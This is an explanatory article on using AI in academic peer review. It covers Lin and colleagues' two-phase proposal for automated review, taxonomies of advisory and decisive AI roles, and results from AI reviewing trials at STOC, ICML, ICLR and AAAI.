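# AI in peer review: from assisting human reviewers to replacing them

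## Peer review and the two-phase proposal

Peer review is the practice of having researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Until recently, people did nearly all of the judging, and software handled chores such as checking for plagiarism and finding suitable reviewers. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now take in a whole manuscript and write a review of it, which raises the question of whether AI should keep assisting human reviewers or at some point replace them. Jialiang Lin and colleagues proposed an answer in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and revised it in 2023. Under their proposal, AI would assist reviewers for a few decades and then review and decide without them.

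### From submission to decision

A manuscript submitted to a journal goes first to an editor, who checks whether it fits the journal's scope, follows its format and looks worth outside experts' time. Many manuscripts are rejected at this point, before any reviewer sees them. This is called desk rejection, and at selective journals it is the usual outcome. *Nature* put its desk rejection rate at about 60% in 2006, and *Nature Microbiology* reported about 80% in 2016. The editor sends the remaining papers to reviewers, typically two or more researchers in the same field, who work unpaid and usually anonymously. Each reviewer writes a report that summarizes the paper, criticizes it in detail and recommends accepting, revising or rejecting it. The editor weighs the reports and decides. If the editor asks for revisions, the authors rework the paper and answer the criticisms, and the same reviewers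 often assess it again.

In computer science, conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields. They handle thousands of papers at once on a fixed schedule, so they need more layers of people. Program chairs run the whole process, senior area chairs work under them, and each area chair oversees a batch of papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to read. Conferences can also desk-reject papers, sometimes for misconduct. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, for example, may reject a paper without review if someone declares false conflicts of interest to influence who reviews it. Once the reviews are in, the authors respond, the reviewers discuss the paper with the area chair, and the area chair writes a meta-review, summarizing the reviews and recommending a decision.

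Area chairs do much more than average the scores. *Refining the Review Cycle*, NeurIPS's notice to its 2026 area chairs, says their judgement "largely determines our program". That year the conference also tried an early meta-review, which area chairs write to give authors context before they respond. Funders review grant proposals in much the same way, often with a panel in place of the area chair.

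Peer review both selects papers and improves them. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues point out in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that publication decisions feed into hiring, promotion and grants, so a rejection can harm an author much more than a delay would. Reviewers improve papers by catching errors, asking for missing experiments and telling authors where the argument is hard to follow. A desk rejection is almost entirely selection, since the author may learn very little from it, while a long, careful report on a paper that was always going to be accepted is almost entirely improvement. The distinction matters for automation because an author can ignore a bad suggestion from a machine but not a bad rejection.

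### Too many papers

Even before LLMs, peer review was slow and relied heavily on a few people. In the studies that Porsdam Mann and colleagues collected, the usual wait between submission and publication was roughly nine to eighteen months, depending on the field. Reviewers spent well over 100 million hours reviewing in 2020, and about a tenth of them wrote around half of all reviews. They have also become harder to recruit. At five Elsevier journals, researchers accepted 43.6% of invitations to review in 2010 and 30.9% in 2017. At those rates, an editor who wanted two reviewers would have needed to send four or five invitations in 2010 and six or seven in 2017.

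AI conferences are the extreme case. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) added up submissions to the three flagship AI conferences: NeurIPS, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

| Year | ICLR and ICML together | NeurIPS | All three |
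|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,584 | 9,467 | 17,051 |
| 2021 | 8,527 | 9,122 | 17,649 |
| 2022 | 9,052 | 10,411 | 19,463 |
| 2023 | 11,493 | 12,345 | 23,838 |
| 2024 | 16,957 | 15,671 | 32,628 |
| 2025 | 23,779 | 21,575 | 45,354 |
| 2026 | 44,180 | 29,703 (estimate) | 73,883 (estimate) |

The NeurIPS figure for 2026 is a projection that assumes the previous year's growth rate, so the 2026 total is less certain than the others. The trend does not depend on this projection, because submissions to ICLR and ICML alone rose from 23,779 in 2025 to 44,180 in 2026, nearly as many as all three conferences received in 2025.

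It is less clear how much of this growth comes from AI-assisted writing. Jayaram and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused it, though they cite an estimate that at least 17.5% of computer science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv already showed signs of AI generation in 2024. Most of them work at Google, and they built the reviewing tool named in their paper's title, so they have some interest in describing human review as a bottleneck.

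NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference relied on 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs to review that year's submissions. That is about 13 papers for each area chair and 108 for each senior area chair. The program chairs added that growth makes the process noisier as well as more laborious. That seems plausible, since more than 1,600 area chairs are supposed to apply a single standard.

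### What Lin and colleagues proposed

Lin and colleagues started from the same complaints, that peer review was inefficient and its results were hard to reproduce. Many tools already helped with parts of it, and most researchers thought of AI as an assistant to editors and reviewers. Lin and colleagues thought the limitations would persist for as long as humans took part, so they described a process without humans and named it automated scholarly paper review (ASPR). Computers review a manuscript for a particular journal or conference, by that venue's standards, and produce a complete report with a summary, comments, scores and a decision on acceptance.

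The pipeline has four stages. The system first parses the manuscript, turning a PDF into text, tables, figures and formulas that a program can process. It then screens the paper for format, plagiarism, machine-generated nonsense, article type and fit with the venue, roughly the checks that can lead to a desk rejection. The main review covers originality, soundness, clarity and significance. Finally, the system writes the report.

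In 2021 no single model could do all this, so Lin and colleagues had to build the pipeline from narrower tools. For originality, they pointed to methods that detect unusual combinations of references. For soundness, one candidate was statcheck, a program that extracts the statistics in a paper and recomputes the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect). For significance, they suggested predicting how many citations a paper would attract, or comparing its results with the best published ones on the same task.

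These are proxies, and some are weak. A paper can cite an unusual mix of sources and still contain nothing new. Lin and colleagues conceded that a citation predictor that draws on authors' track records and affiliations would favour prestigious institutions and penalise people early in their careers.

Their early design also left out any exchange with authors. A rejected author would receive the comments, revise the paper and submit it again as a new manuscript. Review would still select papers about as well, but it would do less to improve them, because an author who thinks a criticism rests on a misreading would have nobody to tell.

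Lin and colleagues expected ASPR to be introduced in two phases. In the coexistence phase, AI assists while humans write the reviews and make the decisions. In the independent phase, AI does the work of both reviewers and editors without human involvement. ASPR can become independent once its review reports are completely explainable, reasonable and comprehensive.

The two-phase proposal includes rules for the coexistence phase. Editors should read a paper before rejecting it, whatever the system recommends. Reviewers should write their own report before comparing it with the AI's. Responsibility stays with the humans. The rule that reviewers write first is the most interesting because it protects their independence. Reviewers who have already committed to an opinion can use the AI's report to find what they missed, whereas those who start from the AI's report may never form a separate opinion.

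But these rules save hardly anyone time. A reviewer who follows them still does a full review and then has to compare it with the AI's, and an editor still reads every paper. Reviews may well get better, but if the reason to bring in AI is the large number of submissions, coexistence on these terms does little to help, and most of the reduction in workload has to wait for independence. Until then, tired reviewers will be tempted to skip their own review.

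Lin and colleagues also set rules for both phases. Authors should not write unnaturally to score well with the system, let alone train programs to produce high-scoring papers. Providers should encrypt the manuscripts they receive and use them only for review.

### The distance to independence

Given the state of the technology, Lin and colleagues estimated that the independent phase would not arrive until the 2050s, and they named four main obstacles.

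Data was one problem. Most available collections of papers and reviews came from computer science, and most rejected manuscripts never become public, so a system would learn mainly from papers that had succeeded. Lin and colleagues expected this to cause errors. The system might reject very original work because it looked unlike past successes, or accept flawed work because it had seen too few failures.

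Parsing was another obstacle. Programs still made errors with special characters, tables and formulas, and models of the time represented long documents poorly. In an early version of the paper, Lin and colleagues said that a parser for this purpose should get every punctuation mark right. The third obstacle was interaction between the system and authors, which was too immature to include.

The last was reasoning. A reviewer has to judge whether the methods can answer the research question and whether the conclusions follow from the results, and Lin and colleagues thought computers were some way from doing this reliably. In the early version, they even tied the full realisation of ASPR to the arrival of "strong AI".

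Beyond these four, they called for work on explaining the system's judgements, so that users would have reason to trust them, and for a single model to replace the chain of separate tools. In the 2023 revision, soon after ChatGPT's release, they added that the field should embrace the changes LLMs were bringing.

The date is hard to interpret, partly because the test for independence is so demanding. It requires completely explainable, reasonable and comprehensive reports, which human reviewers do not write either, so a system could outperform the typical reviewer for years and still fail. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue for comparing any use of AI in review with the documented performance of the existing system rather than with an ideal. By that standard, independence, or at least the argument about it, could come much sooner than the 2050s.

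Lin and colleagues seem to have been drawn to this comparative standard too, because it appears among the questions they left open. They ask what the criteria are for entering the independent phase, and whether a system would need to match human experts or exceed them. If human experts are the benchmark, they also ask how to develop the standard and which experts should represent humanity. The choice of experts matters because a system might match a typical conference reviewer but fall well short of the best specialist on a paper's exact topic, so whether it passes depends on whom the testers invite.

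An independent system would also raise a problem of authority, because it would combine the powers of editor and reviewer. Lin and colleagues asked where that authority would come from and who would stand behind it. They suggested that, by convention, a qualified and independent third party should evaluate the algorithm, the training data and the performance before launch. This is a sensible start, but someone would still have to give the evaluator its authority.

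Lin and colleagues also asked who is responsible for the system's mistakes. Their examples cover both functions of review: the system might reject a valuable paper or accept a defective one, and it might give authors wrong advice on revision or write insulting or discriminatory comments. They asked whether the users, the developers or the organisation that approved the system should be blamed, and whether they should share liability, but did not settle the question. An intermediate draft called responsibility the main issue of the independent phase, and the final version named both responsibility and authority.

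### Coexistence arrives early

Four years after the first version, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* that the coexistence phase had begun. Lin is the survey's corresponding author, so it is a follow-up rather than an outside verdict. The main evidence was that many reviewers were already using LLMs to generate their reports and publishers had started writing policies about it.

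This is a kind of coexistence, but it differs from the one Lin and colleagues prescribed, in which reviewers form a view first and then consult an LLM. A reviewer who has an LLM generate the report has probably done neither. Institutions did not plan this use either, since twelve of the 22 publishers that Zhuang and colleagues tabulated prohibited reviewers from using such tools to write reviews.

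The survey also shows how quickly some of the old obstacles disappeared. Earlier models could usually process fewer than 6,000 tokens at a time (a token is about three quarters of a word), which is too few for most papers. In June 2023 a version of GPT-3.5 could process 16,000, and limits of 64,000 followed soon after. Newer models could also read figures and tables and search the web for recent work. They could hold a conversation over several turns, so a system could consider an author's reply, which the original design had ruled out.

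The survey by Zhuang and colleagues is now out of date on how well LLMs review, because it covered only papers that appeared in 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 accounted for nearly a third of the model uses it counted. The LLM reviewers it described wrote generic comments, scored most papers too generously and gave different verdicts on the same paper from one run to the next. Some of the underlying experiments were small. One tested whether models could find a single mistake planted in each of thirteen computer science papers, and they found seven. In another, a researcher had a model grade 51 of his own papers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, had barely entered the literature on reviewing, so the survey contains little evidence about the ability that Lin and colleagues had found most lacking.

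Zhuang and colleagues nonetheless expected publishers to adopt ASPR as a standard tool "in the near future". That is much sooner than a forecast for the 2050s, but adopting a tool is a much smaller step than handing over the decision. They referred readers to the 2023 paper on bias, fairness and accountability, saying the core issues had hardly changed. The questions of who sets the standard and who answers for mistakes were therefore still open when coexistence began.

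## Advisory and decisive roles

Lin and colleagues' two phases do not cover a conference where AI writes the reviews and a human area chair decides, which is beyond coexistence but not yet independent. The coexistence phase is also very broad. It includes both a proof checker that authors run before they submit and a tool that selects papers for rejection, although an error in selection could keep a paper from being published while an error in proof checking might waste an afternoon.

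### Four roles for AI

Jayaram and colleagues, who built Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), propose four roles instead. In Role 1, authors use AI before submission and remain fully responsible for the paper. Two conferences have tried PAT in this role. Authors can fix mistakes early, but weak papers look stronger once AI has cleaned up their obvious problems, so reviewers have to work harder to tell them from good ones.

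In Role 2, reviewers can use AI to answer questions about the paper, look for flaws and draft a review. This speeds up the early stages of reviewing. But AI sometimes invents criticisms, so reviewers may spend their time checking the AI's review instead of the paper, and they still have to look for problems the AI missed. Where a venue has no clear policy, reviewers may hide their use of AI and then defend its mistakes against the authors' objections to protect their own standing. Jayaram and colleagues suggest letting authors flag points they think AI made up.

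In Role 3, AI is a supporting reviewer that writes a full review without seeing the human ones, and the human reviewers do not see its review before they submit theirs. It assesses only objective matters, such as whether a proof holds or an experiment is well designed. In a variant called Role 3.5, it also gives a rating or recommends acceptance or rejection. Both roles save a lot of human reviewing time but make it more likely that an invented criticism affects a decision. In the extreme version, AI writes all the reviews, and the only human left is the area chair, who reads them and decides.

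Role 4 is total automation. Jayaram and colleagues argue for it on the grounds of consistency. When NeurIPS sent a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, while choosing papers at random would have produced about 35% disagreement. An AI system might be more consistent. But consistency doesn't make decisions good, since a program that accepted papers by the length of their titles would be perfectly consistent. Jayaram and colleagues also warn that full automation could narrow the range of opinion, which worries them most in the humanities. They suggest trying it where less is at stake, in a repository called "AIrXiv" that would host only papers that had passed several rounds of AI review. A paper there would carry more prestige than an ordinary preprint but less than a human-reviewed publication.

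Jayaram and colleagues compare their roles with the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Those levels, which run from 0 to 5, describe how driver and machine divide the work, not how well the car drives. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which sorts AI research systems into six levels of autonomy, makes this distinction explicit and calls for autonomy, capability and reliability to be reported separately. Likewise, a peer-review system in Role 4 is not necessarily a better reviewer than one in Role 1. Peer review is much harder to put on one scale than driving, however, because driving is a single continuous task, while peer review consists of several tasks that different people do at different times.

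### Task and weight

Screening and meta-review, for example, are not separate categories among the four roles. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers both by ranking uses of AI by their authority over the evaluation. Feedback to authors ranks lowest because it has no direct influence on publication. Next is help for reviewers, which can change an official report but leaves the reviewer responsible for it. An additional AI review becomes part of the formal discussion, and scoring, screening and meta-review bring AI closer still to the decision. Wang and colleagues warn that AI's ability at one level does not justify using it at the next. A system that gives authors helpful comments may still miss a fatal flaw, and one that agrees with existing reviews may still make unreliable decisions.

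This scale is better for the purpose, but it still combines which task the AI does with how much its output counts, and the two can vary separately. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences in computational linguistics, has a tool called REVAS that gives feedback on draft reviews. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*, reviewers can choose to paste in the weaknesses they have listed and can ignore the suggestions. REVAS proposes no scores and has no part in decisions. If area chairs discarded every criticism that REVAS marked as poor, it would be doing the same task, but its output would count for far more. Role 3 has the same ambiguity, since it covers both a conference where AI writes one of each paper's four reviews and one where it writes all four.

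*AutoResearch AI* (2026) comes closer to separating advisory from decisive roles. Its five levels of research automation distinguish who carries out the work from who has the authority to validate it. At one level, AI does much of the research and humans decide whether to accept the result. But formal authority is only a guide to how much an AI's output counts, because an editor may have the right to overrule the AI and never do it.

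### A counterfactual test

A more direct approach is to measure how much outcomes depend on the AI's output, by changing that output while keeping the papers, people and procedure the same, and counting how many outcomes change. The AI's role is advisory if reversing all its recommendations would alter two outcomes in a hundred, and decisive if it would alter ninety, no matter who signs the decision letters. Many real uses will fall between these, which is a reason to measure decisiveness by degree.

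A low override rate does not show that an AI is decisive, because people might have reached the same decisions without it. In a hypothetical case, an editor sees the AI's verdicts on 100 papers and agrees with 95 of them, an override rate of 5%. If comparable editors who do not see the verdicts agree with 94 of them, the AI changed almost no decisions. If those editors agree with only 70, the AI changed at least 25 decisions with the same 5% override rate, since it reduced disagreements from 30 to five. It changed more than 25 if seeing the verdict also pushed the editor away from it on some papers, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

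A high override rate does not show that an editor is independent either. An editor who overrules the AI on 30 papers, but would have disagreed with it on 60 if judging alone, has still deferred to it on at least 30.

Comparing editors who see the AI's verdict with editors who do not shows how many decisions the AI changed, but not what editors would have decided if the verdicts had been different. In the case where unaided editors agree on 94 papers, the editor who sees the verdict may be reading every paper carefully, or may be accepting every verdict without checking it, when the verdicts happen to match what most editors would decide. The difference would become visible only after, say, a faulty update, or once authors had learned to manipulate the system. Organisers could find out earlier by altering some of the verdicts in a trial and discarding the resulting decisions.

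Even then, the test does not distinguish deference from persuasion. An AI may point out a false step in a proof, and an editor may check the step, agree and reject the paper. The outcome depended on the AI, but the editor still made a judgement. Planting unfounded criticisms helps distinguish the two, because an editor who checks them will dismiss them. But the same editor could easily miss a real flaw that the AI had left out, so a person can independently judge every criticism the AI raises and still depend on it to find the flaws.

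Estimates from live reviewing are scarce. Wang and colleagues report one by Russo Latona and colleagues (2025), who compared similar submissions to ICLR 2024 with and without an AI-assisted review. Submissions with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, and the gap was 4.9 points for borderline papers. Russo Latona and colleagues inferred AI use from the text of the reviews and could not assign it at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. AI may have influenced acceptance, but the conference had given it no authority over those decisions, and its use counts only as reviewer assistance on either scale.

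### Hard cases

An AI's role is decisive when it proposes a desk rejection and an editor confirms it with one click. The editor formally makes the decision, but the paper would have gone out to reviewers if the AI had passed it.

A venue can give the human step more weight. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, planned to have an AI report assess papers against a rubric. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* says that when the report pointed towards early rejection, an associate chair would read the paper and form a judgement. If the associate chair favoured rejection, two more senior chairs would have to confirm it. The AI would still influence which papers were rejected early, because only papers it flagged would get this scrutiny, and an equally weak paper that it rated well would go on to full review. The associate chair would also read the paper together with the AI's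 assessment, whereas Lin and colleagues wanted reviewers to reach their own view first.

The organisers have since listed the rubric tool as not used in CHI 2027's peer review. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out the principle that "assistance is not authority" and concede that promising a "human in the loop" is not enough to secure it. A venue must also specify what the system produces, who sees it, what they should do with it and what happens when they disagree with it. These are the right questions, but the answers describe how people should behave, and only the counterfactual test would show whether they behave that way.

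An AI review can be decisive even without a score. AAAI, a large AI conference, added unscored AI reviews to its 2026 process. Suppose that the human reviewers write three lines each, while the AI writes four pages with a specific objection to the main experiment. The area chair has little else to go on, so a different AI review would probably have led to a different decision. In such cases, the AI's influence depends on how much effort the human reviewers make, and they may make less if they know that a detailed AI review is coming.

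If AI only breaks ties, and ten papers in a hundred are tied, it decides those ten and its decisiveness is 10%. But an AI that slightly favours one method or style of writing would favour it in every tie, and over several years this could shape a field more than the 10% suggests. A coin toss would avoid this bias, and would arguably choose just as well between papers that reviewers could not separate.

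Finally, an AI might decide automatically, with a human looking at the case only if the author appeals. Suppose it rejects 100 papers, ten authors appeal, and the editor reverses four decisions. The AI's decision stands for the other 96, but the low reversal rate does not show that those rejections were right. Most authors did not appeal, and those who did may have been the most confident or the best connected. No one will appeal a mistaken acceptance either. This AI is decisive in nearly every case by the counterfactual test, whoever the law would say made the decisions.

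### Letting machines verify and people judge

Many proposals try to limit AI's role by having machines check whether a paper is correct while people judge whether it matters. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, ask whether a venue would still need its second and third reviewers if a machine handled verification and one human expert handled significance. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that researchers submit structured, executable files, so that software could run many of the checks and experts could concentrate on "significance, novelty, and taste".

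If the division is to leave people in charge, four things have to be true:

1. Reviewing divides into verifying claims and judging significance.
2. AI can do the verifying reliably.
3. AI cannot judge significance, or should not.
4. Whoever judges significance controls the decision.

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) provides some evidence on whether reviewing divides this way. Na and Kim had AI models sort 17,654 comments from reviews of 500 ICLR 2026 submissions into assessments, which test a paper's claims and methods against evidence and scholarly standards, and calibrations, which judge how valuable the contribution is and whether it suits the venue. The models classed 80.5% as assessments, 17.4% as calibrations and about 2% as neither. Comments on the same topic can fall into different classes. For example, "someone published this method first" is an assessment, while "this is not novel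 enough for ICLR" is a calibration, although both are about novelty.

The distinction between assessments and calibrations is not always clear. Five people who sorted a separate set of 470 comments agreed unanimously on 352, about three quarters, and most of the remaining disagreements were over whether a comment was an assessment or a calibration. Na and Kim stress that assessments involve judgement too. Deciding whether an experiment has an adequate baseline requires a view of what counts as adequate, and researchers in the same field can differ on that.

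AI's ability to verify is improving quickly in some areas. Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. PAT found 89.7% of the errors, while a single call to the underlying model found 55.2%. Every paper contained an error, so the test did not measure how often PAT would object to a correct proof. There is less reason to trust AI to judge whether evidence supports a paper's claims. In an experiment described by Wang and colleagues, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) edited accepted AI papers. Some edits broke the support for a critical claim, while others were only superficial. Automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edits.

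Part of the unevenness comes from the research itself. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines the effective cost of verification as c/κ, where c is the cost of checking a claim and κ, between 0 and 1, is how decisive the resulting evidence is. A long proof takes a lot of work to check, but the check usually settles the matter. A simulation may take little work to run but settle very little if it leaves out the mechanism that matters in the real world. AI can make the simulation even easier to rerun without making it more realistic. A division of labour that works in mathematics may therefore fail in much of engineering or social science.

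The claim that AI cannot judge significance is getting harder to defend. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat human ones on every measure they could construct, even though the human reviewers were well-paid experts whose reviews editors and authors had judged unusually good. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, distinguishes improving papers, which AI can do, from choosing which to publish, which needs an accountable editor with human reviewers the editor trusts. However, human performance is weak support for leaving that choice to people. Dougherty and Kiesler themselves cite the conclusion from a NeurIPS experiment that the conference was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. If that holds generally, having machines verify papers and people judge their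 significance would leave people with the part of the job they do worst.

A stronger version of the premise concerns who has the authority to decide instead of what AI is able to do. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that people judge from a short brief whether the research is worth pursuing, while machines verify a detailed appendix. To the objection that a model could choose a field's goals as rationally as people can, Kostakos replies that the choice depends on values, and that values belong to those who have to live with the outcomes. No performance result can refute this argument, so it is much more durable than a claim about what AI cannot do.

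But this argument doesn't show that humans must judge each paper. A research community could set its own goals and let AI apply them to individual papers, much as a funder sets priorities and leaves staff to apply them. Defenders of human judgement could answer that researchers often work out what they value by arguing over particular papers, so nobody could write the criteria down in advance. That seems right for very original work but less convincing for the typical submission.

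The premise that whoever judges significance controls the decision is probably the weakest of the four. Under Kostakos's proposal, a brief fails if its claims do not trace back to a sound appendix, however worthwhile the research sounds. The machine therefore has a veto, which is decisive by the counterfactual test whenever the machine uses it, and it could do so often. Na and Kim found that calibrations make up a nearly three times larger share of the comments under strengths than of those under weaknesses, so reviewers' objections mostly concern verification, which machines would take over. A count of comments does not show which ones led to rejection, but it suggests that verification supplies many of the reasons for it.

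You and colleagues' model points the same way. They measure how closely a venue's scores track the true value of papers by the correlation

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where q is the probability that reviewers verify a paper instead of relying on superficial signs of quality, and r is the variance of the errors those signs introduce, divided by the variance of true value. With r = 1, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the correlation from 0.74 to 0.89. The formula treats each score as a blend of verified and unverified judgement. If reviewers instead verify some papers fully and others not at all, (1 − q)² becomes 1 − q, and the correlation rises only from 0.73 to 0.82. Either way, verification improves selection by changing which papers score well, so the more useful it is, the more outcomes depend on whoever does it.

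*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes that AI may check statistics, code, references and compliance with a venue's requirements, but that a human reviewer whose name the editor knows should understand and evaluate the central argument and answer for the recommendation. A reviewer who has done this is in a position to overrule a failed check, and the editor can test the reviewer's understanding by asking for an explanation of the paper. The drawback is that someone still has to read the paper closely enough to explain it, which takes up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

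## AI reviewing in use

Venues already use AI at nearly every stage of review. Most of the published evidence comes from official trials, which have mostly kept AI well away from the decision. There is less evidence on uses nearer the decision, such as screening, or on reviews that people quietly delegate to a chatbot.

### Help for authors

Google offered PAT to authors at two conferences, the Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC) in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026. Jayaram and colleagues report that PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. It ran once on each manuscript, several days to a few weeks before the deadline, and only the authors saw the result.

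In the version ICML authors used, one model divides the paper into segments, which can overlap, and gives the harder ones more computing time. Other models check each segment with access to the whole paper. A final model merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch any papers or theorems the others made up. The earlier STOC version looked only for mathematical errors.

Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said PAT had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% had run new experiments because of its comments. At STOC, where authors specialize in proofs, 11.6% of 124 respondents reported a gap that serious. One author had missed a bug for months and had to change or add seven or eight pages.

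More than 90% of respondents at each conference found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said that most or all of it was factually grounded. Both can be true because catching one real error before the deadline can make up for a lot of wasted checking. Authors also know their own papers well enough to dismiss a false alarm quickly. An area chair with a dozen other papers to handle would find false alarms much harder to dismiss, so the authors' satisfaction is weak evidence for giving the same output to the people who decide which papers to accept.

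The two surveys drew fewer than one response for every five submissions, and authors who found PAT useless may not have bothered to answer. There was also no comparison group, and Jayaram and colleagues do not report whether papers that went through PAT ended up with fewer errors than similar papers that did not, or whether reviewers liked them better.

### Feedback for reviewers

ICLR 2025 tested AI one step closer to the decision by having it comment on reviews in a randomised trial, which is unusual in this field. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results, and a journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

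The papers were randomly divided into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews. An hour after a selected review was submitted, a chain of five LLMs read it together with the paper. Two independently proposed comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and the last put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then checked the feedback before it was sent. Of the selected reviews, 2,692 received no feedback because they needed no improvement, and another 829 received none because their feedback failed the tests.

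Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. The system had no access to the reviewer's scores and did not suggest new criticisms. It asked reviewers to make vague comments specific, pointed out answers they had overlooked in the paper and flagged unprofessional remarks. Most of its feedback was about vague comments, since it had to quote the paper before telling a reviewer that they had misread it. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

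Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted an estimated 12,222 of 69,836 suggestions. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so the result does not cover the three quarters who did not revise. Among all reviewers selected to receive feedback, including those who ignored it or never got any, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

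The effects on the later discussion were also small. Authors' replies were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, also not a significant difference.

With roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on acceptance but not one of two or three points, which would be a few hundred papers at a conference of this size. It also did not test whether the decisions got better.

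*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys and interviews with some of the reviewers. They thought the feedback was relevant but doubted that it had much substance. They welcomed help with clarity and resisted anything that challenged their authority to evaluate papers. This fits a system that mainly asked for more detail, and it suggests that reviewers would be less receptive to one that offered stronger criticism.

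### An AI review for every paper

AAAI's 2026 conference went further and gave every main-track paper that reached full review, 22,977 in all, one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them. The main account is *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), by the team that built the system. OpenAI supplied the model, GPT-5, and donated the computing credits as a sponsor of the conference.

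The system worked through each paper in a fixed order:

1. It resampled the images to a standard resolution and converted the PDF into structured text, because early tests had shown the model misreading equations and tables in the PDF alone.
2. It examined the paper's story, meaning the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supported the main claim.
3. It assessed the presentation.
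4. It checked the evaluations, including baselines, datasets and statistics, and could run code to do so.
5. It checked the correctness of equations, proofs and algorithms, again with the option of running code.
6. It judged significance by searching the web for related work, with instructions to ignore anything that had not been through peer review.
7. It drafted a review, criticised its own draft against the paper and wrote a final version.

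Each stage could draw on the results of the earlier ones. A second, smaller model then looked for reviews that revealed an author's identity, used offensive language, showed signs of bias or lacked a required part. Team members read every review it flagged. The second model never saw the papers, so it could not catch mistakes about them. The team also checked 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews. All the cited works existed, and only one citation had an error, which was a wrong venue.

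The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, so cost is no longer a strong argument against an extra AI review, though people still have to read it.

AAAI limited the AI's influence by leaving scores and recommendations out of the AI review and by adding it to the usual human reviews rather than replacing any of them. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), humans made all the decisions, and senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content.

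In the first phase, senior committee members and area chairs used at least two human reviews and one AI review of each paper to choose which papers went on to the second. Only authors whose papers went on could respond, so a mistaken AI criticism could contribute to a rejection before the authors had seen it. In the second phase, authors could rebut the AI review like any other. The system did not revise its review in reply, so it was up to the human reviewers to take the rebuttal into account. Senior committee members also received an AI summary of the reviews and the discussion. This summary arguably influences the decision more directly than the AI review does, since a busy reader may rely on it instead of the full exchange.

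Biswas and colleagues measured how well the system found problems by using a model to insert weaknesses into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system's reviews with those an LLM produced from a single request, and another model judged whether each review identified the inserted weakness.

| Where the weakness was | Found by a single prompt | Found by the full system |
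|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All 783 weaknesses | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The staged design clearly helps. The system did worst on significance, partly because it left out problems it had already found. The stage that dealt with significance found 53.3% of the weaknesses in that area, but the final review mentioned only 44.8%. The benchmark does not measure how often the system would criticise something that was fine. Weaknesses written by one LLM may also be easier for another to spot than the ones researchers produce themselves.

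In the pilot's survey, authors and committee members rated individual human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, submitting 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader had not considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three: overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The most frequent complaint about the pilot in the written comments was poor judgement of novelty and significance.

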